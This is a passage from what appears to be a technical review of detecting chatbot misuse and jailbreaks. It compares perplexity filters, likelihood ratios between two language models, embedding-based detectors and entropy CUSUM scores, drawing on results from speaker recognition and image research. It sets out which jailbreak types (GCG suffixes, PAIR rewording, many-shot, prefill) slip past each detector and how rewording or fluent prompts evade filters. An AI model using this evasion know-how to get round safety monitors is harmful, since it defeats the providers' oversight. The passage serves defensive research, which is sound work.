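The impostor recordings must resemble the calls the system will receive. *Analysis of Score Normalization in Multilingual Speaker Recognition* (Matějka, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this matters. Its main test was NIST's 2016 evaluation, which used calls in Tagalog and Cantonese over telephone channels that the system's training data did not represent. The table shows a cost that combines misses and false acceptances, assuming that only 1% or 0.5% of claims are genuine; lower is better. S-norm is the average of the Z-norm and T-norm scores, and ZT-norm applies the two in series.

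| Method | Reference recordings from other languages and channels | Reference recordings from the same languages and channels | Both sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Z-norm | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.866 |
| T-norm | 0.900 | 0.751 | 0.837 |
| ZT-norm | 0.981 | 0.803 | 0.827 |
| S-norm | 0.879 | 0.748 | 0.829 |
| S-norm with the 200 most similar recordings | 0.892 | 0.680 | 0.677 |

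With mismatched recordings, the best method reduced the detection cost by only 8%, and ZT-norm increased it. Every method worked better with matched recordings. The detection cost was lowest when all the recordings were pooled and the system selected the 200 most similar to each recording being compared. The system selected them by score alone, but across all tests 68% were in the right language and 92% were from speakers of the right sex.

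Normalisation isn't always worthwhile, even with good data. Matějka and colleagues note that the best systems in NIST's 2010 and 2012 evaluations did not use it, probably because those evaluations were only in English and had plenty of matching training data. When they normalised scores on the 2010 calls using recordings from very different conditions, the results sometimes got worse.

A chatbot provider faces a larger version of this problem, because its users write in many languages about almost anything. One obvious approach is to compare each prompt with the most similar ordinary prompts in a large and varied pool. The speaker methods assume that none of the reference recordings come from the person being tested, but a pool of past prompts may contain misuse that nobody noticed. Picking the most similar prompts would then compare an attack with earlier attacks of the same kind, and the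 background model would subtract the misuse signal.

### Clothes, digits and bacteria

Ren and colleagues tested their method on images as well as DNA. They trained a model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested whether its likelihood could identify handwritten digits as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.091, which means that, given a random digit and a random garment, the model assigned the digit a higher likelihood about nine times out of ten.

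The digits had higher likelihoods because they had more black background than the clothes, and black background was easy for the model to predict. Across images, the share of black pixels correlated with the log-likelihood at 0.85.

Ren and colleagues built the background model as they had for DNA, by training a second copy of the network on corrupted data. Here the data were the same clothing pictures with randomly chosen pixels replaced. Replacing 30% of the pixels worked best in most runs. Subtracting the second copy's log-likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996 in the run they highlight, and to 0.994 on average over ten runs. In a similar test with colour photographs and pictures of house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.93.

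These figures depend on how the background model was tuned. Ren and colleagues tried nine combinations of the replacement rate and a penalty on large network weights, and compared them on a third image dataset, NotMNIST. Six did worse than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.798. When they tuned on artificially altered clothing pictures instead, the AUROC on digits was still 0.958, and they concluded that the settings are easy to tune. That may be true when the unwanted images differ from the normal ones as much as digits differ from clothes. For subtler differences, a provider might need examples of the misuse it hopes to catch in order to choose the background model.

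The DNA results better indicate how the method performs on a hard problem. Normalisation raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755 and lowered the FPR at 80% TPR from 66% to 47%. Even with this improvement, the detector still misclassifies nearly half of one class at this setting. The familiar and unfamiliar bacteria were spread across the same family tree, and the method did better on bacteria that were genetically further from the familiar ones. Harmful and harmless prompts are often similarly close to each other.

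### Correcting for complexity

Black pixels are a problem only in certain images. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that the general problem is that models give simple images high likelihoods. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, gave the images higher likelihood at each step, even though none of them looked like a photograph.

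They measure complexity by the size of an image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across collections was −0.9 or stronger, so the likelihood mostly measured how well an image compressed. Their corrected score is the compression score listed earlier, the model's negative log-likelihood in bits minus the compressed size in bits. A compressor that produces a file of L(x) bits in effect assigns x a probability of 2^(−L(x)). The corrected score is therefore a log-likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a background model that needs no training.

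With one type of model, the correction raised the AUROC on pictures of house numbers from 0.083 to 0.929. With the same model, it raised the AUROC only from 0.526 to 0.535 on CIFAR-100, a collection very similar to CIFAR-10. Some of their classes overlap, so the test is partly unfair, but it also shows what happens when familiar and unfamiliar images are about equally complex. On TinyImageNet, another set of photographs, the AUROC fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

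The choice of compressor is a setting, although Serrà and colleagues present the method as having none. In the test with clothes and digits, one of their models had an AUROC of 0.997 with the FLIF compressor, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

The correction can also make harmless inputs look more suspicious. Serrà and colleagues compared the scores of training images with those of unseen images from the same collection, which a good detector should score alike. With the other type of model, the AUROC for separating the two sets rose from 0.564 to 0.618 after the correction. A provider with the same problem would score ordinary new prompts as slightly more suspicious than the ones it had trained on.

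### What the successes had in common

In each of these cases, researchers could measure the nuisance with a single number or label: microphone type, share of black pixels, proportion of G and C in the DNA, or compressed size. They could then check that it correlated with the score before the correction and much less afterwards. Ren and colleagues did this for DNA and found the corrected score was roughly independent of the G and C content.

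The normal class was also fairly closed: telephone speech in known languages, ten kinds of clothing or ten groups of bacteria. A background model can learn such a class from modest amounts of data. The universal background model, for example, used an hour of speech per sex. When the speech class expanded to new languages in 2016, the choice of reference recordings became one of the main influences on performance.

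Nobody in these experiments was trying to evade detection. Nobody had added black pixels to the digit images to make them look like shoes, and the callers were not disguising their voices. Physical limits would also have constrained an attacker, since a caller can use a different telephone but can't easily change the shape of their throat, though that limit has weakened as speech synthesis has improved. The experiments show that normalisation can correct for accidental variation, but they did not test deliberate variation.

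### Rare words and unequal lengths

A few thousand words make up most of ordinary text, but a language also has a huge number of rare words, including drug names, surnames, part numbers and misspellings. Many harmless prompts contain at least one. Language models are trained on few examples of each rare word, so the probabilities they assign to these words are unreliable, and subtracting one model's log-probability from the other's combines the errors of both. If one model gives a part number a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in 100,000, that single token moves the log-ratio by 2.3. At a very low false positive rate, errors like this could determine where the threshold falls.

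A partial remedy, borrowed from the speaker systems, is to make one language model by giving a copy of the other some extra training. The two should then mostly agree about words that did not occur in that training, just as the two voice models agreed about sounds the customer had never made. The agreement will be less exact, though, because extra training of a neural network changes weights that affect every word, whereas in the voice models the curve for an unheard sound stayed as it was.

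Length is a second difficulty. All the DNA sequences had 250 letters, and Serrà and colleagues resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels, but a prompt can be three words or a whole book. The log-probability of a text is a sum over tokens, so it falls as the text gets longer. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) found this sum so sensitive to length that they instead used perplexity, which is based on the average per token. Reynolds and colleagues often divided their totals by the length of the recording for the same reason.

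Averaging over tokens corrects the typical score for prompt length, but the spread of scores still depends on length. Suppose that on benign text each token's log-ratio has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and that tokens are independent. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.63 for a 10-token prompt and 0.063 for a 1,000-token prompt. If half of the traffic is of each length, a 1% FPR overall requires a threshold of about 1.3, and nearly all the false positives are short prompts. The detector misses a long attack that raises the average by 0.5, even though that score is almost eight standard deviations above the benign mean for its length.

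Adding up the tokens' log-ratios instead of averaging them reverses the problem. The threshold is then about 130, and a 10-token attack that raises every token's log-ratio by 2 reaches only 20. The z-scoring described earlier solves this if the spread σ(x) depends on length. Real tokens aren't independent, so the provider would have to measure how the spread changes with length instead of assuming the square-root rule.

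Even that does not help when only part of a prompt is harmful. If a user adds a 20-token request to a 2,000-token document, and each of those 20 tokens raises the log-ratio by 3, the average rises by 0.03, which is less than one standard deviation for a text of that length. A provider could score passages separately and take the highest score, but a long harmless document would then have many more chances to produce a false positive.

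### Several languages in one prompt

A single prompt may contain a question in Spanish, an error message in English and forty lines of Python. These parts differ in how predictable they are. Code repeats names and brackets that a language model predicts easily, while a list of hexadecimal addresses is close to random. One background score for the whole prompt averages over parts that need different corrections.

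The multilingual speaker results are the closest measured comparison, though there the language varied between whole recordings. S-norm with the 200 most similar recordings cut the detection cost from 0.954 to 0.742 when the reference recordings came from similar telephone channels but other languages, compared with 0.680 when the languages also matched. This suggests that a language mismatch would weaken normalisation without making it useless. However, a prompt can change language mid-sentence, so even selecting similar reference prompts might fail to find a good match. How much this matters for misuse detection would need to be measured.

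### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues divide unfamiliar text into text with a semantic shift and text with a background shift. They assume a classification task, such as judging whether a review is positive, and split a text's features into two independent groups. The distribution of semantic features, such as the words "dull" or "beautifully", depends on the label. Background features, such as the words "film" or "book", have the same distribution whatever the label. A semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, and a background shift is a change in the background features.

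They then compared two ways of detecting unfamiliar text. One used the perplexity of GPT-2, a small language model, after further training on the familiar text. The other used the confidence of a classifier trained on the same text, treating low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. The table gives AUROCs for some of their tests.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Main shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
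|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopaedia entries in four classes | Entries in ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews edited slightly to reverse the verdict | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Pairs of sentences | Such pairs with a phrase added five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 |

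Perplexity was better in 11 of the 12 main tests of background shift, and classifier confidence was better in both main tests of semantic shift. For a provider, this is close to the worst possible pattern. Perplexity separated business reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987, although both are harmless, which would mean that almost any new subject or style among benign users produces high scores. The provider wants to detect a change in intent, which is a semantic shift, and perplexity does little better than guessing on the edited reviews.

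*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) found that other detectors also behave differently on the two kinds of shift. Its own method, which measures how smoothly a network transforms a text from one layer to the next, did best of those compared on a background shift from film reviews to business reviews, but poorly on a semantic shift. Some of the other detectors did worse than guessing on the background shift. The paper suggests that the classifiers were more confident about the unfamiliar text than the familiar text because business reviews are longer and contain more clues to the reviewer's opinion.

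In theory, a background model can correct for background variation. In the decomposition of Ren and colleagues, subtracting the background model's score cancels the background term and leaves the semantic term. For text, the case for this correction rests on that theoretical argument, because Arora and colleagues tested plain perplexity but no normalised score.

Whether the cancellation extends to a new kind of background depends on the choice of background model. Suppose a service that has only seen English starts receiving prompts in French. If the background model is a corrupted copy trained on the service's own traffic, both models fit French about equally badly and most of the effect should cancel. If the background model is instead a general language model, it fits French well, while a benign model trained from scratch on English traffic doesn't. The log-ratio then rises for every French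 prompt, so normalisation causes false positives that it was meant to prevent.

The test with repeated phrases shows another correctable nuisance. Language models assign high probability to continued repetition, so repetition lowers perplexity. The AUROC of 0.196 means that the altered texts usually had lower perplexity than the originals, and Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this. A background language model would also assign high probability to the repetition, so subtracting its score should remove much of the effect.

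Semantic shift is harder to detect. The edited reviews differ from the originals in only a few words. A perfect background model would cancel the contribution of all the other words, but with real models, small differences in how the models score the hundreds of unchanged words could easily outweigh the effect of the changed ones. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on labelled examples of both the original and edited reviews, and even that had an AUROC of only 0.775.

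### When the topic is evidence

Misuse detection also breaks the assumption that background features are independent of the label. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask about the same substance in nearly the same words, so topic looks like a nuisance. But poisoners ask about toxicology far more often than the average user does, so topic is also evidence. If each prompt x has one topic, the log-likelihood ratio splits into

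log [p_misuse(topic) / p_benign(topic)] + log [p_misuse(x | topic) / p_benign(x | topic)].

The first term measures how much more common the topic is in misuse than in benign prompts, and the second measures how suspicious the request is for its topic. If toxicology makes up 1% of benign prompts and 20% of misuse, the first term adds 3.0 to the score of every toxicology prompt, including those from toxicologists.

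A background model that corrected perfectly for topic would remove the first term, so the toxicologist would be no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. But by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ranking with both terms has the highest possible TPR at any overall FPR, so this correction cannot raise the detection rate. This conflict doesn't arise with handsets, unless impostors tend to use one type of microphone.

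Correcting for topic may still help, because real detectors probably give it too much weight. Their training data often contain harmful examples on alarming topics and harmless examples on dull ones, so a classifier can do well by learning the topics. Arora and colleagues cite evidence from a related task, in which a standard classifier of toxic comments was 34.2% less accurate on its worst group than on average when comments were grouped by the demographic identities they mention. They warn that such a model may flag a comment merely for mentioning a group. Subtracting part of the topic's effect could then improve both fairness and accuracy, but the right fraction depends on how common misuse is within each topic, which a provider can't learn from benign data.

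### The same meaning in other words

Unlike a speaker, who has one voice, a request can be worded in many ways. A language model assigns a probability to the exact words, so two prompts with the same meaning can get very different scores. Normalising against a background model removes only the part of this difference that both models share, and the rest remains as noise.

In the earlier worked example, the normalised detector caught 69% of attacks at 1% FPR. If each rewording gave an independent score, someone who tried three wordings would have a 67% chance of getting at least one past the detector, but the detector would also have a 97% chance of flagging at least one. Whether rewording defeats the detector therefore depends partly on whether the provider judges prompts one at a time or looks at an account's whole history.

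Attackers can only reword a request so far. The language model must still be able to interpret it, and a very indirect question may get a useless answer. But these limits are much looser than those on someone imitating a stranger's voice.

### Four domains compared

Network intrusion detection, the subject of Axelsson's argument about false alarms, falls between speech and language. Protocols fix the format of the traffic, but new applications keep changing what is normal, and an attacker has some freedom within the format. In the table, E marks entries supported by the measurements above, and A marks entries that rest on argument.

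| Domain | Nuisance | How closed the benign class is | What an attacker can change at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Microphone, channel and language (E) | Fairly closed within one language and channel; normalising across them works less well (E) | The telephone and the words, but not easily the voice (A) |
| Images | Black pixels and complexity (E) | Closed in the tests, with ten kinds of object (E) | Background, cropping and small changes to pixels (A) |
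| Network traffic | Volume, time of day and mix of applications (A) | Closed in format, open in content (A) | Timing, padding and order, as long as the traffic still works (A) |
| Language | Length, style and repetition (E); topic and rare words (A) | Open for a general chatbot (A) | Wording, length, language and layout, as long as the request stays clear (A) |

The entries for language describe a general chatbot. A bank's help service has a far more closed benign class, since nearly all its users ask about accounts and payments. A background model could learn that traffic much as the universal background model learned telephone speech, and a request for malware would stand out however it was worded.

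Anyone working with text can start from a general language model already trained on a large part of what people write, an advantage the older fields lacked. Ren and colleagues had to build a background model for each problem by corrupting its training data. A general language model also covers rare words, foreign languages and code better than any model fitted to one service's traffic.

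## How is a prompt's likelihood compared with a background language model?

Perplexity is the simplest suspicion score a language model can provide, but it doesn't correct for text that is rare for harmless reasons. Comparing two models' probabilities for the same prompt should correct for this, since both should assign such text a low probability. The evidence that this works on jailbreaks is weak, although the reasoning is sound. In one test, the ratio of two language models' probabilities caught at most 10% of any type of attack at a 1% false-positive rate. Related methods have better results, but at higher false-positive rates.

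### Whole-prompt and windowed perplexity

For a prompt x made of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

A whole-prompt filter flags x when this number exceeds a threshold. The number depends on which model supplies p. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attack studies usually compute it with the model under attack, while defences more often use one strong model for every prompt. A threshold from one study may therefore be of little use in another.

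Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a 200-token question has an average log-probability of −3 per token, and an attacker appends 20 tokens that average −8. The perplexity of the whole prompt rises only from 20 to 32. A windowed filter instead splits the prompt into blocks of w tokens and uses the highest perplexity of any block:

WPPL(x) = max over blocks B of exp( −(1/w) Σ_{i in B} log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

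With blocks of 10 tokens, the suffix now scores about 3,000. Using blocks also causes more false alarms on long prompts. If each harmless block independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 20-token prompt has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm and a 2,000-token prompt has an 18% chance.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised 20-token suffix to a harmful request. On five language models, the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of the attacks and the windowed filter missed none. The whole-prompt filter also wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%, with rates for individual models between about 2.5% and 16%. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting one in ten harmless queries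 would be untenable, though they thought the filter could still be useful for sending prompts to further checks.

They had set each threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a collection of undisguised harmful requests, so every AdvBench request passed both filters. They did not choose the thresholds to meet a target FPR, and calibrating on benign prompts could have lowered it. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit that used fluent jailbreaks, a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the records were successful attacks.

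### Why a single threshold flags rare but harmless text

Because models assign low probability to rare words, a correct sentence about an uncommon reagent, or code full of unusual variable names, can have higher perplexity than a clumsy sentence about the weather. In languages with little training data, the tokeniser also often breaks words into many short pieces, and an average over such pieces is hard to compare with one over English words. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) left Swahili and Finnish out of the benign prompts in one test to avoid extreme effects of this kind, but a provider with Swahili-speaking users can't exclude Swahili prompts.

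Suppose that 95% of harmless prompts are everyday chat with an average negative log-probability of 2.6 per token, and 5% are technical, with an average of 4.8. Within each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold for an overall false positive rate of 1% is then about 5.2, which flags one in five technical prompts and almost no everyday ones. A fluent misuse prompt scoring 4.1 would not be flagged. Lowering the threshold to 4.1 would catch it, but would also flag 92% of the technical prompts.

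### The ratio of two language models

The correction needs a second language model. With one model of misuse and one of benign prompts, the per-token log-likelihood ratio is

R(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log p_misuse(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − log p_benign(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ].

This is the earlier misuse-against-benign score divided by the prompt's length. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the benign model's perplexity to the misuse model's. The formula requires both models to split text into the same tokens. If they don't, the provider can divide the difference between their total log-probabilities by the number of characters.

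Here are three prompts with invented average log-probabilities.

| Prompt | Misuse model | Benign model | Benign-model perplexity | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | −3.0 | −2.6 | 13 | −0.4 |
| Technical chemistry | −5.0 | −4.8 | 122 | −0.2 |
| Misuse | −3.4 | −4.1 | 60 | +0.7 |

Benign-model perplexity ranks the chemistry prompt as the most suspicious, so any threshold low enough to flag the misuse prompt also flags the chemistry prompt. The misuse model alone does no better, because it gives its highest probability to the ordinary chat, whose common words are also common in misuse prompts. The ratio ranks the misuse prompt first, because it is the only one of the three that the misuse model predicts better than the benign model. The chemistry prompt is hard for both models to predict, so most of that difficulty cancels in the ratio.

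If both models were exact, an average log ratio of 0.7 per token would outweigh the invented service's 10,000-to-1 odds against misuse after fourteen tokens. But real models' errors also add up across tokens, so a provider can't read the total as literal odds.

The cancellation also requires the two models to predict chemistry text about equally well. If the benign model had been trained on little chemistry and gave the technical prompt −5.8 instead of −4.8, the prompt's ratio would be +0.8 and it would again rank above the misuse prompt. This could easily happen because misuse examples are likely to contain plenty of alarming chemistry, while a sample of everyday traffic may contain almost none. Adding harmless technical prompts to the benign training data would address the problem more directly than changing the threshold.

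### An aligned model against an unaligned one

Training a good model of misuse requires many examples of misuse. As a substitute, Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, tried an existing language model retrained to stop refusing harmful requests.

Their detector comes from a theory about why a model's behaviour can change abruptly. They treat everything a model might write as a mixture of modes, such as a safe mode and a harmful one. If the harmful mode has weight w and gives a text x the probability p_harmful(x), Bayes' rule gives the chance that x came from that mode as

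w × p_harmful(x) / p(x),

where p is the model as a whole. A text that is much more probable under the harmful mode than under the whole model is therefore suspicious. The retrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B stood in for the harmful mode and the original, aligned model for the whole, so the score was log p_unaligned(x) − log p_aligned(x). Li, Karan and Chen computed it once on the prompt and once on the model's reply.

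The benign data were conversations from UltraChat and prompts from XSTest, which contains harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The harmful data were requests from the Circuit Breakers dataset, combined with seven types of jailbreak. The comparison included a small neural network trained on the aligned model's activations, and perplexity under that model. The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR).

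| Type of jailbreak | Ratio, prompt | Ratio, reply | Perplexity, prompt | Perplexity, reply | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (optimised but readable) | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 20.5% | 100% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.0% | 3.0% | 57.6% | 15.0% | 95.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 2.8% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| Many-shot (many example exchanges) | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 100% |
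| PAIR (reworded by another model) | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 83.3% |
| Prefill (reply begun by the attacker) | 7.7% | 5.1% | 7.7% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 0.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 20.0% | 66.3% |

For five of the seven attack types, the better of the ratio's two versions caught between 6% and 10% of attacks. Flagging 1% of all inputs at random would catch 1%, so the ratio contained some information. But it beat plain perplexity on the same text in only two cases, many-shot prompts and PAIR replies, and the activation classifier did much better on every type. In the invented service, a detector that caught 10% of misuse at a 1% false positive rate would flag 10 misuse prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones.

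Li, Karan and Chen suggest that the ratio did poorly because the retrained model is only a proxy for the harmful mode. A more specific reason to expect trouble is that retraining a model to stop refusing mainly changes its replies. It needn't change the probabilities the model assigns to users' prompts, so the two models may give a jailbreak prompt nearly the same probability. Scoring replies is also difficult, because when a jailbreak succeeds, the aligned model itself generates the harmful reply and so gives it a fairly high probability after that prompt. According to the theory, most of the difference between safe and harmful replies is in the first few tokens, where a safe reply would begin to refuse, so scoring the whole reply adds noise from all the later tokens.

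The spam detector described at the start did much better. Each of its two models had extra training on one of the kinds of text that the ratio had to separate. The jailbreak result is therefore poor evidence against likelihood ratios in general, but it does suggest that an unaligned model can't replace a model of misuse prompts.

The results may also look slightly better than they would in use, because the benign test data included only prompts that Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse. This filter removed some of the harmless questions most easily mistaken for harmful ones. The results include no AUROC, so they don't show whether the ratio ranks inputs well at higher false-positive rates.

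### Two distributions over prompts and replies

A likelihood ratio can be computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, instead of from the probability of the exact words. *PROOD* (Tint, Findings of EMNLP 2025) fits two distributions to embeddings.

The method starts from a label for the unwanted category, such as "harmful or illegal". A language model, Llama 3, writes 200 prompts that match the label and 200 that don't. To make them varied, each must include a word picked at random from a list of 1,000. The model being protected answers all of them, and an encoder turns each prompt and each reply into d numbers. Joining the two lists gives a vector z of length 2d. PROOD fits one multivariate bell curve to the matching examples and another to the rest, and the score is

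log p_matching(z) − log p_other(z).

The second curve is the background model. It describes embeddings, so two wordings with the same meaning should get similar scores. This avoids some of the noise that wording adds to language-model probabilities. Including the reply can also settle what an ambiguous prompt means. Tint's example is a question about how to "kill a child", which may be about a process in an operating system.

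With so few examples, the bell curves have to be simple. Tint lets each prompt dimension vary together only with the corresponding reply dimension, and treats all other pairs as uncorrelated. Estimating every correlation would have required more than 8 million parameters, and a version that tried it had an F1 score of 0 on all three test sets. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so 0 means that the detector found nothing.)

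The table covers the two tests with full figures. In TrustLLM, the unwanted prompts are those a model can't answer without tools, such as questions about the current weather. AdvBench contains harmful requests. COOD is an earlier detector that compares embeddings with generated examples. The last column is probably the FPR at a threshold that catches 95% of unwanted prompts.

| Method | Test | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
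|---|---|---|---|
| PROOD | TrustLLM | 0.991 | 1.8% |
| COOD | TrustLLM | 0.962 | 2.2% |
| Cosine distance | TrustLLM | 0.788 | 14.1% |
| PROOD | AdvBench | 0.979 | 2.1% |
| COOD | AdvBench | 0.821 | 7.8% |
| Cosine distance | AdvBench | 0.801 | 9.7% |

PROOD's AUROC gain on AdvBench looks large, but its size is uncertain because some of the baseline figures are inconsistent. The table reports that COOD catches 95% of attacks at 7.8% FPR and has an AUROC of 0.821. A detector with that detection rate must also catch at least 95% of attacks at every higher FPR, so its AUROC must be at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.078), or 0.876. Both results for cosine distance fail the same check, while PROOD's own figures pass it.

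Neither test measures the low false-positive rates that matter most to a large provider. The TrustLLM test used 300 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm already gives a rate of 0.33%. Both tests took their harmless prompts from Self-Instruct, a collection of ordinary instructions that are easy to tell from requests for help with crimes. OR-Bench is more relevant because its harmless prompts look harmful. PROOD also scored highest there, with an average F1 of 0.927, against 0.911 for GPT-4 and 0.891 for COOD. But an F1 score doesn't give the false-positive rate, and the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

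The default threshold assumes the same balance as these tests. PROOD flags a prompt when its estimated probability of matching the label exceeds 99%, and treats this as equivalent to a log-ratio above 4.6. The two are equivalent if half of all prompts are unwanted. If one in 10,000 is unwanted, a log-ratio of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of only about 1%, even when both distributions are exact.

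It is also unclear how much of PROOD's gain comes from the ratio. Tint replaced the two bell curves with COOD's scoring formula, which also compares an input with both sets of examples, but differently, and F1 on AdvBench fell only from 0.934 to 0.922. COOD itself, which uses only prompts, scored 0.871. If the replacement formula also used the replies, as the description suggests, most of the gain came from using the replies. None of these variants removed the background examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much normalising helps.

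### A running total of entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for the point at which an attack begins inside a prompt. Their score uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) log p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. Perplexity depends on how surprising the actual tokens were. Entropy is the surprise that the model expects before it sees the next one.

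The baseline for this score comes from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message. From the entropies of its tokens, the method takes the median μ₀ and a robust estimate of the spread, σ₀, and converts each entropy in the user's message to Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ₀) / σ₀. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero,

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and uses the highest value of W as the prompt's score. This is a form of CUSUM, a test that Page introduced in 1954 for detecting lasting changes in a series of measurements. One very uncertain token with Z = 5 adds 5, and the total soon drains away if later tokens are below the baseline. Forty tokens that each exceed it by 0.5 build up to 20.

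Every user of a service gets the same baseline, and no benign user traffic goes into it. Dividing by σ₀ only rescales the scores. Subtracting μ₀ matters more because it determines which tokens raise the total and which lower it, but it can't adjust for a prompt's topic or language. A harmless 1,000-token document that stays 0.1 above the baseline reaches a total of 100, five times that of the 40-token burst. The method relies on Alshaalan and Rodrigues's observation that user requests generally have entropies similar to those of the system prompt. They warn that a change in benign traffic could require recalibration.

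#### Matching benign and adversarial perplexity

Many evaluations pair strange-looking attacks with plain benign prompts, so a detector can do well just by recognising strange text. To prevent this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues took the perplexities of attacks from three families designed to read fluently, sorted them into 70 bins, and sampled benign prompts to match their distribution. Half of the benign prompts came from TyDiQA, a set of multilingual questions, and half from OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions. For each of six language models, the test had 1,012 benign prompts and 1,012 attacks from five families.

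Whole-prompt perplexity then had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, close to chance, as the matching was meant to ensure. The entropy method reached 0.82 to 0.91, and the best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91. The entropy method did better than that filter on four models, equally well on one and worse on one.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured the AUROC on Llama 2 7B for each signal with each way of combining tokens. Most of the improvement came from keeping a running total.

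| Signal | Highest single token | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.783 | 0.918 |
| Entropy | 0.706 | 0.878 |

Ordinary log-probability, from which perplexity is calculated, did better than entropy in both columns. The entropy method's advantage over windowed perplexity also depended on choosing the threshold with examples of each type of attack. When one attack family was left out of that choice and then used for testing, the average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for the entropy method and 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity.

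#### When benign prompts are more surprising than attacks

In a second test on Llama 2 7B, with 724 attacks and nearly 800 benign prompts, Alshaalan and Rodrigues multiplied the target perplexities by two and then by three. This made the benign prompts usually more surprising than the fluent attacks, as technical or multilingual traffic might be. They chose a new threshold for each condition to maximise F1.

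| Benign perplexity target | Windowed perplexity: AUROC | FPR | TPR | Entropy total: AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as attacks | 0.81 | 37% | 82% | 0.84 | 29% | 84% |
| Twice as high | 0.73 | 49% | 80% | 0.89 | 20% | 83% |
| Three times as high | 0.67 | 99% | 100% | 0.90 | 18% | 84% |

The 99% FPR is partly a result of how the threshold was chosen. When about half of the prompts are attacks, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of about 0.65, and no other threshold for the windowed filter did much better. The fall in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.67 is a better measure of how much detection worsened. On the larger test, averaged over all six models, AUROC fell much less, from 0.833 to 0.804, while the entropy method's AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.884.

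Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute the improvement to a difference in entropy, which stays steady in unusual benign text but changes abruptly with an optimised suffix. Prompt length may also have contributed. Short questions tend to have high perplexity because the model has little context, and the running total has fewer tokens over which to grow. The gain is in ranking and at high false-positive rates; the lowest rate in the table is 18%. Because Alshaalan and Rodrigues retuned the thresholds each time, the test also doesn't show what would happen if a provider kept its threshold while its traffic changed.

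Another experiment allows an estimate at a low FPR. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the entropy score to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, and treated the rest as benign. The stream had 16,573 benign prompts and 724 attacks. With the first version of Llama Guard, this filtering cut the calls by 42%. The published precision and TPR imply that the FPR fell from about 1.1% to 0.8%, while the TPR fell from 85% to 82%. With the second version, it cut the calls by 34%, the FPR stayed at about 0.7%, and the TPR fell from 67% to 65%.

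## How are a model's internal activations compared with benign reference data?

The probability of a prompt depends on its exact wording, but a model's activations may also reflect what the prompt asks for. In the test by Li, Karan and Chen, a small classifier trained on activations caught far more jailbreaks than the ratio of two language models' probabilities. Other detectors measure how far a prompt's activations are from those of stored reference prompts. If all the stored prompts are benign, a harmless prompt on a new subject can be as far from them as an attack is. Adding harmful examples helps, but the detector in the most direct test still flagged 24% of harmless inputs.

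### Activations as points in space

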